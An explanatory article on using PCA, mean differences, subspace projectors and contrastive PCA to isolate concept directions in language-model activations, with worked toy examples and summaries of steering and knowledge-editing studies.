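# Subspace projection and contextual PCA for isolating concept directions in neural networks

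## Activations, concept directions and projection

Subspace projection splits a vector into the part inside a chosen set of directions and the part outside it. Researchers apply it to the vectors that a neural network computes between input and output, hoping to separate one concept, such as politeness or refusal, from everything else in those vectors. They can then measure the concept, strengthen it or try to remove it. They usually choose the directions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds whatever varies most. In a language model, that may well be the topic, language or format of the text rather than the concept. "Contextual PCA" is a loose name for various versions of PCA that use comparison data to select which variation to keep.

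### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of d numbers for each token. This list is the activation, written h, and it represents a point in d-dimensional space. According to *Week 4*, a Northeastern University course page on the geometry of representations, d is typically between 768 and 12,288.

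Most language models are transformers. A transformer layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Both add their output to the activation already there. After layer ℓ the activation is therefore a running sum:

h_ℓ = h₀ + Σ (attention output of layer j + MLP output of layer j), for j = 1 to ℓ

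Here h₀ is the vector that the model first looks up for the token, and the running sum is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the stream as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. Its formula, like the one above, leaves out the normalisation steps. Everything the model has computed about a token, such as the subject of the passage, the language or the tone, is added into the same d numbers, and the architecture does not label the separate contributions.

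Looking at the d numbers one at a time does not help much. Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, which gives the individual coordinates some meaning. The residual stream has no such operation, so there is no particular reason to expect a concept to line up with a coordinate. Models may also encode far more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap. This is the superposition hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues call unproven for large language models. Either way, it makes sense to look for a direction that combines many coordinates.

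### Concepts as directions, and where that fails

Under the linear representation hypothesis, a unit vector v in activation space can represent a concept. Adding a multiple of v to an activation h should then push the model's behaviour towards the concept, and the dot product vᵀh should roughly measure how much of the concept is present. In the strong version, this applies to every concept, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions. The weak version covers only some concepts. Barez and colleagues judge the hypothesis "a useful approximation that holds in some settings".

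The weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that some features are represented linearly, is hard to refute because a defender can always say that a counterexample was not one of the "some". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a testable claim has to specify the model, the layer, the exact feature and the dataset. Their best illustration is a 2023 experiment by Neel Nanda and co-workers, in which the choice of concept determined whether the representation looked linear. They studied a small model that had learned the board game Othello from records of play. A linear probe, meaning a linear predictor fitted to activations, told black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but told "my stone" from "your stone" with 99% accuracy.

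Some concepts need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that those models use the circles for calendar arithmetic. A circle needs two dimensions, so Engels and colleagues regard such features as linear in the sense that a small linear subspace contains them, but non-linear in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension.

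A linear probe can predict a quantity accurately even when the model doesn't represent it along a single direction. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve through about six dimensions. Replacing only the part of the activation in those six dimensions changed where the model broke the line.

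Even in the right subspace, not every point necessarily represents something. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B around the weekday circle in equal steps. The model's behaviour barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between, resembling seven separate states more than a continuous range.

How much a subspace improves on a single direction depends on the concept. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tested concepts with many values, such as animals or countries, by sampling points from each candidate representation, moving activations towards them and scoring the resulting text from 0 to 2. On the model Gemma-3-1B, a single direction scored 1.04 on average, and subspaces centred on the concept's average activation scored between 1.54 and 1.59. Sampling in all directions around that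 average, without a subspace, already scored 1.39, so much of the gain on this model came from centring on the average activation. The same baseline did much worse in the three other models, where the choice of directions evidently mattered more.

### Mean difference, covariance and principal components

The simplest estimate of a concept direction is the mean difference, which is the average activation over examples with the concept minus the average over examples without it.

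m = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

One can also use m as a classifier by taking its dot product with a new activation and comparing the result with a threshold. However, m also captures anything else that differs on average between the two sets of examples. If the polite examples come mostly from business letters and the others from sports forums, m partly represents the difference between business and sport. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that a steering direction from a finite dataset may pick up other factors that occur alongside the concept.

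PCA works from variation and needs no labels. Take n activations with average μ. Their covariance matrix is

C = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ − μ)(hᵢ − μ)ᵀ

The covariance matrix C of the data is a symmetric d × d matrix. Its diagonal entries are the variances of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. For any unit vector u, the variance of the data along u is uᵀCu.

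An eigenvector of C is a vector that C stretches without turning, so that Cu = λu. The number λ is its eigenvalue. The direction of greatest variance has to be an eigenvector, and the proof is short. To maximise uᵀCu while keeping uᵀu = 1, form the Lagrangian

L = uᵀCu − λ(uᵀu − 1)

and set its gradient to zero. This gives 2Cu − 2λu = 0, or Cu = λu. Multiplying on the left by uᵀ gives uᵀCu = λ, so the variance along an eigenvector equals its eigenvalue, and the maximum belongs to the eigenvector with the largest one. That vector is the first principal component. Repeating the argument among directions perpendicular to it yields the second component, and so on down.

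The explained variance of a component is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. This fraction applies only to the set of points analyzed. In the character-count study, six components explained 95% of the variance among 150 average activations, one for each character count. Averaging over many passages had presumably already cancelled most of the variation in subject matter. The same six directions would explain much less of the variance among individual activations.

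### The projector and its three uses

Suppose k directions are in hand. Put them as columns into a d × k matrix W, with each column of length one and all of them perpendicular to one another, so that WᵀW = I. The projector onto their span is

P = WWᵀ

Reading from right to left, Wᵀ computes the k coordinates of a vector inside the subspace and W turns those coordinates back into a vector in the full space. P is symmetric, because (WWᵀ)ᵀ = WWᵀ. Applying it twice changes nothing further:

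P² = W(WᵀW)Wᵀ = WWᵀ = P

The matrix I − P also has both properties, and it keeps exactly what P discards. Every activation h therefore splits as h = Ph + (I − P)h. The two parts are perpendicular, so neither is longer than h.

For example, let d = 2 and let W have the single column (0.6, 0.8). Then P has rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). The vector (5, 0) splits into (1.8, 2.4) inside the subspace and (3.2, −2.4) outside it. Their dot product is 5.76 − 5.76 = 0, and applying P to (1.8, 2.4) returns (1.8, 2.4).

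P depends only on the span of W. If Q is any k × k rotation, then (WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WWᵀ, so infinitely many sets of axes give the same projector. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use this identity to argue that the subspace is meaningful but its individual axes are not. A researcher who wants to name each axis needs a further reason to prefer one set over another.

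People use the same matrix for quite different jobs, and papers do not always keep them apart:

- **Reading.** Compute Wᵀh to see how much of the concept an activation contains. The network runs as before.
- **Filtering an estimated vector.** Replace a mean difference m by Pm, once, before using it. Steering then adds βPm to every activation, where β sets the strength.
- **Editing a live activation.** Change h itself while the model runs, for instance by replacing it with (I − P)h. The size of the change now depends on the input.

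Huang (2026) notes in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that adding a multiple of Pm moves every activation along the same line, however many columns W has. Adding a filtered vector from a ten-dimensional subspace is still a one-dimensional intervention, so two papers that both report "rank 10" may be testing different things.

Success at reading a concept does not guarantee success at editing it, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. There is also a geometric reason. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the vector that represents a feature can be almost perpendicular to the vector that reads it out. This cannot happen if both vectors must have length close to one, but trained networks need not meet that condition.

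### Three axes: topic, concept and noise

A toy model with d = 3 shows how the standard tools can fail. The first axis is topic, the second is the concept (say, politeness) and the third is noise. The target data contain polite and less polite texts on many topics. The background data vary just as much in topic but much less in politeness. The two sets also have different means, partly because of the concept and partly because the topics were not balanced between them.

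| Axis | Target variance | Background variance | Target mean minus background mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Concept | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Noise | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

Both covariance matrices are diagonal, so their eigenvectors are the axes and their eigenvalues are the variances in the table. PCA on the target data returns topic as the first principal component, with 9/13.01 or 69% of the variance, and the concept as the second, with 31%. Keeping one component means P = diag(1, 0, 0), which turns the mean difference (3, 2, 0) into (3, 0, 0). This removes the concept and keeps the nuisance. Keeping two components leaves the mean difference unchanged, so the nuisance remains.

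The mean difference does only a little better. Its length is √13, about 3.61, so the cosine of its angle with the topic axis is 3/3.61 = 0.83, compared with 2/3.61 = 0.55 for the concept axis. Steering with it moves the topic by three units for every two units of politeness. The right projector, diag(0, 1, 0), would turn this vector into (0, 2, 0).

Gupta and colleagues found something similar in a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock hours and all seven days, and ran PCA on the activations at the weekday token. The first component mostly tracked the clock, with differences between hours making up 99% of its variance. The weekdays lay in the plane of the second and third components, almost at right angles to the clock axis. An analyst looking for the day of the week who kept only the first component would therefore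 have isolated the time instead.

In the toy model, the concept axis is easy to identify because the axes are labeled. In real activations, each axis is an unknown mixture of thousands of coordinates, and the researcher must find the concept axis using only two sets of vectors, one target and one background. Contrastive PCA uses differences between the two sets' covariances to find it. In the toy model, these covariances differ only along the concept axis, where the variance is 4 in one set and 1 in the other.

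## What ordinary PCA finds in activations

PCA's results depend on the input vectors. On the toy model's target data, it ranked topic above the concept. To isolate the concept, researchers have run PCA on a single class of examples or on the differences between matched pairs. Matched pairs are more promising, but most PCA software subtracts the mean from the data first, which can remove the concept direction.

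### Pooled activations, one class or pair differences

The simplest input is everything at once. Suppose a researcher pools equal numbers of activations with and without the concept. Call the covariance matrices of the two groups C₊ and C₋, and let m be the mean difference. Each group's average lies m/2 away from the overall average, so the pooled covariance is

C = ½(C₊ + C₋) + ¼mmᵀ

The gap between the groups adds only ‖m‖²/4 to the variance along m, and PCA also counts all the variation within the groups. PCA on the toy model's pooled target and background data gives a first component whose cosine similarity is 0.98 with the topic axis but only 0.18 with the concept axis.

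PCA on one class subtracts the class average before computing the covariance, so it doesn't use the mean difference between classes and finds only how examples with the concept differ from one another. In a set of polite texts, the largest variation might be in the degree of politeness, but subject matter seems more likely.

Taking differences between randomly chosen pairs does not help either. If hᵢ and hⱼ are independent draws from the same pool, the covariance of hᵢ − hⱼ is C + C = 2C, which has the same eigenvectors as C.

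Suppose a researcher instead uses matched pairs, writing each request once politely and once rudely. If topic adds roughly the same vector to both activations, subtracting one from the other mostly cancels the topic and leaves the concept plus whatever else differs within each pair.

### From gender pairs to representation engineering

The idea is older than large language models. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues studied word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector. Their embeddings had 300 dimensions and came from Google News text. They took ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as she/he, daughter/son and Mary/John, and subtracted one vector in each pair from the other.

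The ten differences were not parallel. "Man", for example, is also a verb and an exclamation, and each pair has its own associations. PCA still found one direction that explained most of the variance. When Bolukbasi and colleagues ran the same analysis on ten random unit vectors, averaged over 1,000 draws, the explained variance fell much more gradually from one component to the next. They concluded that the first component probably represents gender, and removed it from words that should be neutral, such as occupations.

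The random comparison makes it unlikely that the pattern is an accident of having only ten vectors. The shared direction may still contain more than gender, because anything that consistently accompanies gender in news text would also remain after the subtraction.

*Representation Engineering* (2023) brought the method to language models as linear artificial tomography (LAT). To find a concept such as truthfulness, the researcher asks the model to consider how much of it a passage contains, and records the activation at the last token. For a function such as honesty, the researcher runs the same text after a prompt that calls for the function and after one that does not. The first principal component of the differences between paired activations is the "reading vector", and its dot product with a new activation gives a score. Typically 5 to 128 examples are enough, and pairs worked best when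 their members differed only in the target concept or function.

Both methods include a step before PCA that is easy to leave out when reimplementing them. Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the midpoint of each pair from both of its words, not the average of all the differences. For functions, *Representation Engineering* multiplies the differences alternately by +1 and −1.

### The centring trap

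Standard PCA begins by subtracting the average of its input. When the input is a set of pair differences dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻, that average is the mean difference m. Expanding the product gives

(1/n) Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ = (1/n) Σ (dᵢ − m)(dᵢ − m)ᵀ + mmᵀ

The left side is the uncentred second moment of the differences, and the first term on the right is the covariance that PCA uses. Centring discards mmᵀ, which contains the consistent effect of the concept. *Constraint-Decomposed Impedance Control from Generative Policy for Articulated Object Manipulation* (2026), a robotics paper, uses the same identity to justify skipping centring, because the average motion in that setting is the progress the robot should make.

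Suppose four pairs have differences (2, 1), (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, −1), where the first coordinate is the concept and the second is the topic. Every pair differs by 2 in the concept, so centring, which subtracts the mean difference (2, 0), removes the concept entirely. The remaining vectors are (0, 1), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, −1), and PCA returns the topic axis.

Reversing the sign of the second and fourth differences makes the average of all four zero, so centring removes nothing. The covariance is then diag(4, 1), whose first component is the concept. Alternating the signs works because reversing a vector leaves dᵢdᵢᵀ unchanged but makes the copies of m cancel in the average. Centring each pair on its midpoint has the same effect, because it turns the pair into +dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers PCA on the centred pairs and PCA on the raw differences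 as separate options.

Centred PCA on differences can still find the concept if its strength varies from pair to pair. If the difference for pair i is dᵢ = aᵢv + eᵢ, where v is the concept direction, aᵢ the size of the concept difference and eᵢ an unrelated remainder, then centring changes the concept's contribution along v from the average of aᵢ² to the variance of aᵢ. This variance is small when a carefully constructed dataset has nearly the same contrast in each pair, so such a dataset may do worse than a sloppy one.

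The extreme case is a fixed positive prompt. Suppose a researcher wants a direction for oceans and compares "Tell me about oceans" with a list of prompts about other things. Let p be the fixed positive activation and nᵢ the negative ones, with average n̄. Then

dᵢ = p − nᵢ

m = p − n̄

dᵢ − m = −(nᵢ − n̄)

The positive activation p cancels, so the covariance of the differences is exactly the covariance of the negatives. The first component is therefore the direction in which the negative prompts' activations vary most. Replacing "oceans" with "volcanoes" would produce the same vector.

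*Two bugs in repeng*, by bamdad, reports that this happened with repeng, a library for making steering vectors. The absolute cosine between the library's PCA direction and the first component of the negatives alone was 1.000 at every layer. PCA directions from two halves of the data agreed only weakly, with a split-half stability of about 0.1 to 0.4, whereas the mean difference on the same data reached about 0.98. The report limits this finding to a constant positive prompt and makes no claim about repeng's normal use, in which the positives vary too.

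A smaller problem is that PCA does not determine the sign of a direction. If v is an eigenvector, so is −v, so the output may point toward either "more polite" or "less polite". *EasySteer* projects the positive and negative examples onto v and reverses v if the positives have the lower average. This step needs labels, so a method that uses it is no longer fully unsupervised.

The other problem is that, for activations with more than 500 dimensions, repeng's default setting selected a randomised algorithm without a fixed seed, so identical data gave different vectors on different runs. The difference was too small to notice for strong concepts, but for weak or abstract ones bamdad found that the cosine between runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90. A cosine of 0.52 is an angle of about 59 degrees, which is enough to change the result of an experiment. Switching to the exact solver fixes the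 inconsistency between runs.

### PCA against the mean difference

If the contrast is perfectly consistent, the mean difference recovers it exactly, but centred PCA cannot find a direction because the differences have no variance. Im and Li (2025) start from this case in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. They also prove that the mean difference is the fixed vector v that minimises the average of ‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖², which is an instance of the fact that an average minimises squared error. This result doesn't directly show which vector changes a model's behaviour best, so the experiments matter more.

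Im and Li steered Llama-7B-Chat on seven behaviours, including refusal, corrigibility and wealth-seeking, using two-option multiple-choice questions. They chose the strength of each vector on separate validation data. Accuracy across the seven behaviours averaged 75% with the mean difference, 57% with classifier weights and 53% with PCA, whether PCA was run on the differences or on the pooled activations. For corrigibility, the positive and negative examples separated along a direction almost perpendicular to the PCA vector.

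Their formula for PCA on differences has no alternating signs, so this is not quite a test of the original LAT recipe. The data may also have put PCA at a disadvantage, because each pair consists of the same question with a different answer letter at the end. If the desired answer is sometimes A and sometimes B, the contrast between the letters varies strongly from pair to pair, and PCA could easily return that contrast. Steering with the mean difference lowered the probability of the right answer for all seven behaviours when Im and Li looked only at questions that the model already tended to answer as desired. With free-form answers, the mean difference came first on four behaviours, and the classifier did better on the other three.

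*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made a larger comparison, testing 500 concepts on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive. Its PCA used only the positive examples. Its version of LAT took differences between random pairs from all the examples and scaled each difference to length one.

Detection was scored by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each output on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings and ranges from 0 to 2.

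| Method in AxBench | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Classifier weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| LAT (random pairs) | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA (positives only) | 0.652 | 0.105 |

Prompting alone scored 0.894 on steering, so none of these four directions steered the model impressively by comparison. PCA did better than chance at detection, even though its input contained no negative examples. Using the whole training set instead of only the positive examples made no significant difference to PCA or LAT, as expected if variation within the groups dominates the pooled covariance.

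The detection scores probably make the mean difference look somewhat better than it is. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training examples and the Gemma model being steered wrote the negative ones, so m also contains the difference between the two models' writing. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. But authorship can't fully explain the scores, because the evaluation included difficult negative examples that GPT-4o-mini also wrote.

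PCA does well on some data. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image representations, found that PCA steered best on photographs with artificial noise or blur, while LAT steered best on photographs with added watermarks. A synthetic change that alters every affected image in much the same way is presumably easier to find by variance than a concept in ordinary text.

### Why good classifier weights can be bad directions

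In AxBench, classifier weights detected concepts about as well as the mean difference did but steered less than half as well. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation from work on image networks in *Navigating Neural Space*. A classifier's weights serve to separate two groups, and the best separation often uses directions unrelated to the concept. Pahde and colleagues call these directions distractors.

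The effect is easy to calculate for linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier. Its weights are proportional to S⁻¹m, where S is the average covariance inside the groups and m is the difference between the group means. Suppose the concept adds (1, 0) to an activation, and the noise has variance 1 in every direction plus an extra 9 along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). Then S has rows (5.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 5.5), and the weights are proportional to (5.5, −4.5). Their cosine with the concept is only 0.77.

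The negative weight helps in reading the concept from an activation. The second coordinate doesn't contain the concept, but it shares much of the first coordinate's noise, so subtracting it makes the concept easier to detect. The groups' averages are 0.74 standard deviations apart along the classifier weights, compared with 0.43 along the true concept direction. However, adding the weights to an activation also lowers the second coordinate unnecessarily.

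Pahde and colleagues suggest reversing the regression, so that the concept label predicts the activation. With two classes, the resulting direction is the difference between the class means. They tested it on networks for skin lesions, hand X-rays and synthetic birds, after adding concepts such as a timestamp or extra brightness to the images. For each image, they computed a true direction by subtracting the activation without the concept from the activation with it. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, and on all three datasets, the mean difference aligned better with the true directions than the classifier's direction did, although the classifier separated the groups better. The true directions are themselves differences between activations, which may favour the mean difference a little, but such a difference is also what "adding the concept" ought to mean.

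The mean difference's advantage over the classifier depends on the distractor being unrelated to the concept label. In the toy model, topics differ on average between the two sets, and the mean difference (3, 2, 0) has a cosine of only 0.55 with the concept axis. Discriminant analysis divides each coordinate by its average variance, giving (0.33, 0.8, 0), which has a cosine of 0.92 with the concept axis. The classifier does better here because topic has a high variance and so gets less weight. Neither method is reliable in general, since classifier weights are distorted by distractors that vary independently of the concept, and the mean difference by distractors that are unbalanced between the two sets.

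### Choosing a component by separation

PCA ranks components by variance, but a researcher with labeled data can compute many components and keep the one that best separates the classes, whatever its rank. Srivastav (2026) did this in *Steering the Language Axis* to find directions that control which language a model writes in.

The study covered seven models with roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters. At each layer, Srivastav computed 150 principal components from the final-token activations of translated sentence pairs, using 20,000 pairs for the smaller models and 10,000 for the larger ones. For each component, Srivastav calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the two languages' averages divided by the standard deviation within the languages. The component with the largest absolute d became the language axis.

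On Qwen 3.5-2B, adding the English-to-Chinese axis at layer 18 made 99.4% of the generated characters Chinese, while a random vector of the same length gave 2.7%. Four larger models from four families each reached complete control in both directions at some layer and strength. A random vector is a fairly easy baseline to beat, since most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions do very little. Another high-variance component would have been a harder test.

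Steering also lowered the model's accuracy on 200 school science questions. Moderate steering moved 98% of the reasoning into Chinese and reduced accuracy from 92% to 80.5%, mostly because answers were badly formatted. Strong steering produced Chinese every time but no valid answers.

The chosen component also beat the mean difference, the reverse of their order in AxBench. With changes of matched size on the same model, the component succeeded in 24.5% of cases from English to Chinese, compared with 11.2% for the mean difference, and in 47.5% from Chinese to English, compared with 25.2%. Srivastav does not expect this result to hold everywhere, but it suggests that PCA did poorly elsewhere partly because the first component was always used.

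Labels help only to the extent that the concept is the main thing they track, so this repair relies on translated pairs to balance topics. If topics are balanced in the toy model, so that the mean difference is (0, 2, 0), Cohen's d is 0 for topic and 1.26 for the concept, and the rule correctly picks the second component. With the original imbalance, the first pooled component is still almost entirely topic, but its Cohen's d is 1.12, compared with 0.86 for the component that is mostly concept, so the rule picks topic.

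The repair can also discard part of the concept. Because PCA chooses components by overall variance, a concept may be spread over several of them or lie beyond the 150th. Srivastav found signs of this when removing the language axis from Qwen 3.5-2B while it was writing Chinese. In early and middle layers, the removal left the share of Chinese characters near its usual 89%. At the final layer, it cut the share to 17.6% but did not erase language completely. Srivastav regards the axis as one useful part of a broader representation.

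### Removing the components of unrelated text

Another repair uses PCA to find what to throw away. The researcher collects activations that should not involve the concept, computes their top k components U, and removes these from the estimated direction:

m′ = m − UUᵀm

In *Orthogonal Representation Editing*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply this to knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a trained model. They first showed that facts with a shared format interfere with one another. MEMIT, an existing editing method, succeeded on 86% of 100 unrelated facts in LLaMA-3-8B. On 100 facts of the form "The capital of [country] is [city]", its success rate was only 71% in French, 64% in Chinese and 56% when the two languages were mixed.

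Yu and colleagues estimated the shared part by running PCA on activations from sentences with the same pattern as the intended edits but different subjects and facts. They removed the top components from each edit vector, which is the difference between the activation for the new fact and the one for the old. They then trained a small module to produce the filtered vectors.

After 2,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B, the method made 94.2% of the requested changes on a question-answering benchmark, compared with 87.4% for the best competitor. On a second benchmark, CounterFact, its average score across edit success, paraphrases and unrelated facts was 91.3, compared with 89.2. It was worse than MEMIT at leaving unrelated facts unchanged on both benchmarks. These results are for the whole system, including a gate that decides where to intervene, so the projection accounts for only part of the improvement.

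The choice of unrelated data determines what the projection removes. For example, if neutral business letters vary in formality, and the formality direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the politeness direction, projecting out formality removes a component of length 0.6 from a unit politeness vector and leaves a vector of length 0.8. The removed component may be what made the original direction effective.

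The risk is greater when the removed components come from the concept data itself. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) computes how each emotion shifts the activations across different tasks, centres these shifts, and removes their top principal components, assuming they reflect the task. If the largest variation after centring were the contrast between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, the method would remove that contrast.

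Even with a suitable background set, too large a k can remove the concept itself. In the toy model, the background's first component is topic, and removing it correctly turns the mean difference (3, 2, 0) into (0, 2, 0). The second component is politeness, because its variance in the background is 1 and the noise variance is only 0.01. Removing two components therefore deletes the concept completely. PCA on the background alone does not account for how much more politeness varies in the target data.

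## Contrastive PCA: subtracting a background covariance

Contrastive PCA subtracts a multiple of the background covariance from the target covariance and then finds the eigenvectors of the result, so a direction ranks highly only if the target data varies more along it than the background data does. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2018) presented the method in *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis* as a general tool for exploring data, and tested it mostly on biological measurements.

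### The algorithm

The inputs are n target activations, m background activations, a contrast weight α of zero or more, and the number of dimensions k.

1. Subtract the target average from each target activation, and the background average from each background activation.
2. Compute the two covariance matrices, C_X for the target and C_Y for the background.
3. Form C = C_X − αC_Y.
4. Find the eigenvectors of C and put the k with the largest eigenvalues into W as columns.

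C is symmetric, so the columns of W are perpendicular and P = WWᵀ is a projector. The Lagrangian argument for ordinary PCA works here too, with C in place of the covariance. The first column is therefore the unit vector v that maximises

vᵀC_Xv − αvᵀC_Yv

and its eigenvalue is the value of this difference. Eigenvalues can now be negative, because the difference between two covariance matrices is generally not a covariance matrix. This also means that the explained variance of a component, as a share of the total, no longer makes sense.

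*Probabilistic Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (Li, Jones and Engelhardt, 2021) gives an equivalent geometric description, in which the subspace lies close to the target data and far from the background data, measured in squared distance. Li and colleagues also point out that values of α may not be comparable between formulas, because some formulas sum the squares without dividing by the number of examples. With 270 target and 135 background examples, a weight of 1 in the formula above corresponds to a weight of 2 in the undivided one.

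Step 1 centres each dataset separately, so the difference between their averages has no effect on the result. Contrastive PCA can find politeness only if politeness varies within the target data, so a mixture of polite and rude texts is a more natural target set than texts that are all equally polite.

Suppose half of the target examples have the concept, and the background resembles the other half. The formula for pooled covariance in the previous section then gives, at α = 1,

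C_X − C_Y = ½(C₊ − C₋) + ¼mmᵀ

where m in mmᵀ is the mean difference between the two halves. If both halves vary internally in the same way, only ¼mmᵀ remains, and the first contrastive component is simply the mean difference. Any imbalance in topic between the polite and rude texts remains too. Subtracting a background removes variation that both datasets share, but it does not balance a badly constructed target set.

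### From ordinary PCA to the null space

At α = 0, the background has no effect, and contrastive PCA is ordinary PCA on the target data. As α increases, contrastive PCA penalizes background variance more heavily. In the limit of infinite α, it selects only directions along which the background does not vary. These directions make up the background's null space, so contrastive PCA becomes ordinary PCA on the target data projected onto that space.

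In the toy model, C is diagonal with entries 9 − 9α for topic, 4 − α for the concept and 0.01 − 0.01α for noise. The first component is the direction with the largest entry.

| α | Topic | Concept | Noise | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 4 | 0.01 | Topic |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.005 | Topic |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | Concept |
| 2 | −9 | 2 | −0.01 | Concept |
| 5 | −36 | −1 | −0.04 | Noise |

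The concept ranks above topic when 4 − α > 9 − 9α, which means α > 0.625. It ranks above noise when 4 − α > 0.01 − 0.01α, which means α < 4.03. Between these two values, keeping one component isolates the concept. Above 4.03, noise ranks first because it has the least background variance, even though it hardly varies in the target either. The toy background has no null space, so the top component is still the noise axis as α → ∞.

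The role of α is easier to see on a graph where each direction is a point, with its target variance on the horizontal axis and its background variance on the vertical axis. One direction beats another if it has more target variance and no more background variance, or the same target variance and less background variance. The unbeaten directions form the lower-right edge of the plotted region. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017) prove in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, an earlier version of the same work, that running through all values of α produces exactly these directions. Half of the proof is immediate, because a direction that beat the one chosen for a given α would also have a higher weighted difference.

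For a given α, the first component corresponds to the point where a line of slope 1/α touches the edge of the region. In the toy model, the region is a triangle with corners at (9, 9) for topic, (4, 1) for the concept and (0.01, 0.01) for noise. Its lower-right edge has a slope of 0.248 from noise to the concept and 1.6 from the concept to topic. A line with a slope between these two touches the triangle only at the concept corner, which gives the same limits on α as before, 1/1.6 = 0.625 and 1/0.248 = 4.03. Increasing α moves the chosen point down and to the left. Both versions of the paper give the opposite direction, which seems to be a mistake.

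### Digits on grass, and the choice of background

In the best-known demonstration, Abid and colleagues superimposed images of handwritten 0s and 1s on photographs of grass to make 5,000 target images of 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 dimensions. The grass accounted for most of the variation, and the first two components of ordinary PCA left the two digits mixed together. With other photographs of grass as the background and α = 2, the first two contrastive components separated the 0s and 1s into two clusters. The first contrastive component had positive weights where the 1s are drawn, negative weights where the 0s are drawn, and little weight elsewhere.

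Later methods have often used the same test, according to *Contrastive Dimension Reduction*, a review of the field by Hawke, Zhang and colleagues (2025). The test is fairly easy because the digits are unrelated to the grass behind them, whereas a concept such as politeness probably depends on the topic.

Photographs of the sky worked about as well as photographs of grass for the background, and so did photographs of bikes in the 2017 version. Abid and colleagues explain that the covariances were similar enough. The target and background datasets can also differ in size, since the algorithm computes each covariance separately.

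A good background dataset contains the variation that the researcher wants to remove but little of the variation that the researcher wants to find. Abid and colleagues suggest using healthy controls as the background for patients, measurements before treatment for measurements after it, a uniform group for a mixed one, and recordings without a signal for recordings with one. One of their target datasets contained protein measurements from mice that had received shock therapy, some of which had Down syndrome. Ordinary PCA did not separate the mice with Down syndrome from those without it. Contrastive PCA mostly separated them when the background was control mice that had received no shocks. Li and colleagues found on the same data that the separation weakened at high weights, and that the background data collapsed to a single point at the largest usable weight, as the null-space limit predicts.

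The background can contain some of the variation we want to find. To distinguish people from five Mexican states by their genes, Abid and colleagues used a background of Mexicans and Europeans. This background must have included some differences between Mexican regions, but the mixture of European and Native American ancestry dominated it, and contrastive PCA placed people from the same state closer together. The background may not need to be closely matched either. *The Rayleigh Quotient and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis II* (Jackson, Carilli and Pachter, 2026) reports that a related method still distinguished tumour from healthy tissue when the background came from an unmatched sample.

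Contrastive PCA can fail when the concept varies as much in the background as in the target. If politeness in the toy model has a variance of 4 in both, its entry becomes 4 − 4α. Topic then comes first for every α below 1 and noise for every α above 1, so no weight recovers the concept.

Suppose instead that the background leaves out a nuisance. The target texts are in several languages, so the variance along a language axis is 6, but nearly all the background texts are in English, so their variance along that axis is only 0.5. The language entry, 6 − 0.5α, is larger than the concept's 4 − α at every α. Contrastive PCA finds whatever varies more in the target than in the background, and the researcher has to make sure that this is the concept. For politeness in a language model, the background should probably cover the same topics, languages and formats in neutral prose. Different backgrounds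 may cover different nuisances, which is one reason to use several contexts.

### Comparing variation is not classification

Contrastive PCA looks for directions along which target and background differ in variance, rather than the direction that best separates them. De Oliveira, Garg and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference in *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA* by comparing a university basketball team with the general public. Linear discriminant analysis, the classifier from the previous section, would probably separate the two groups by height, because players are taller on average. A contrastive method would more likely find age or education, which vary much more among the public than within the team.

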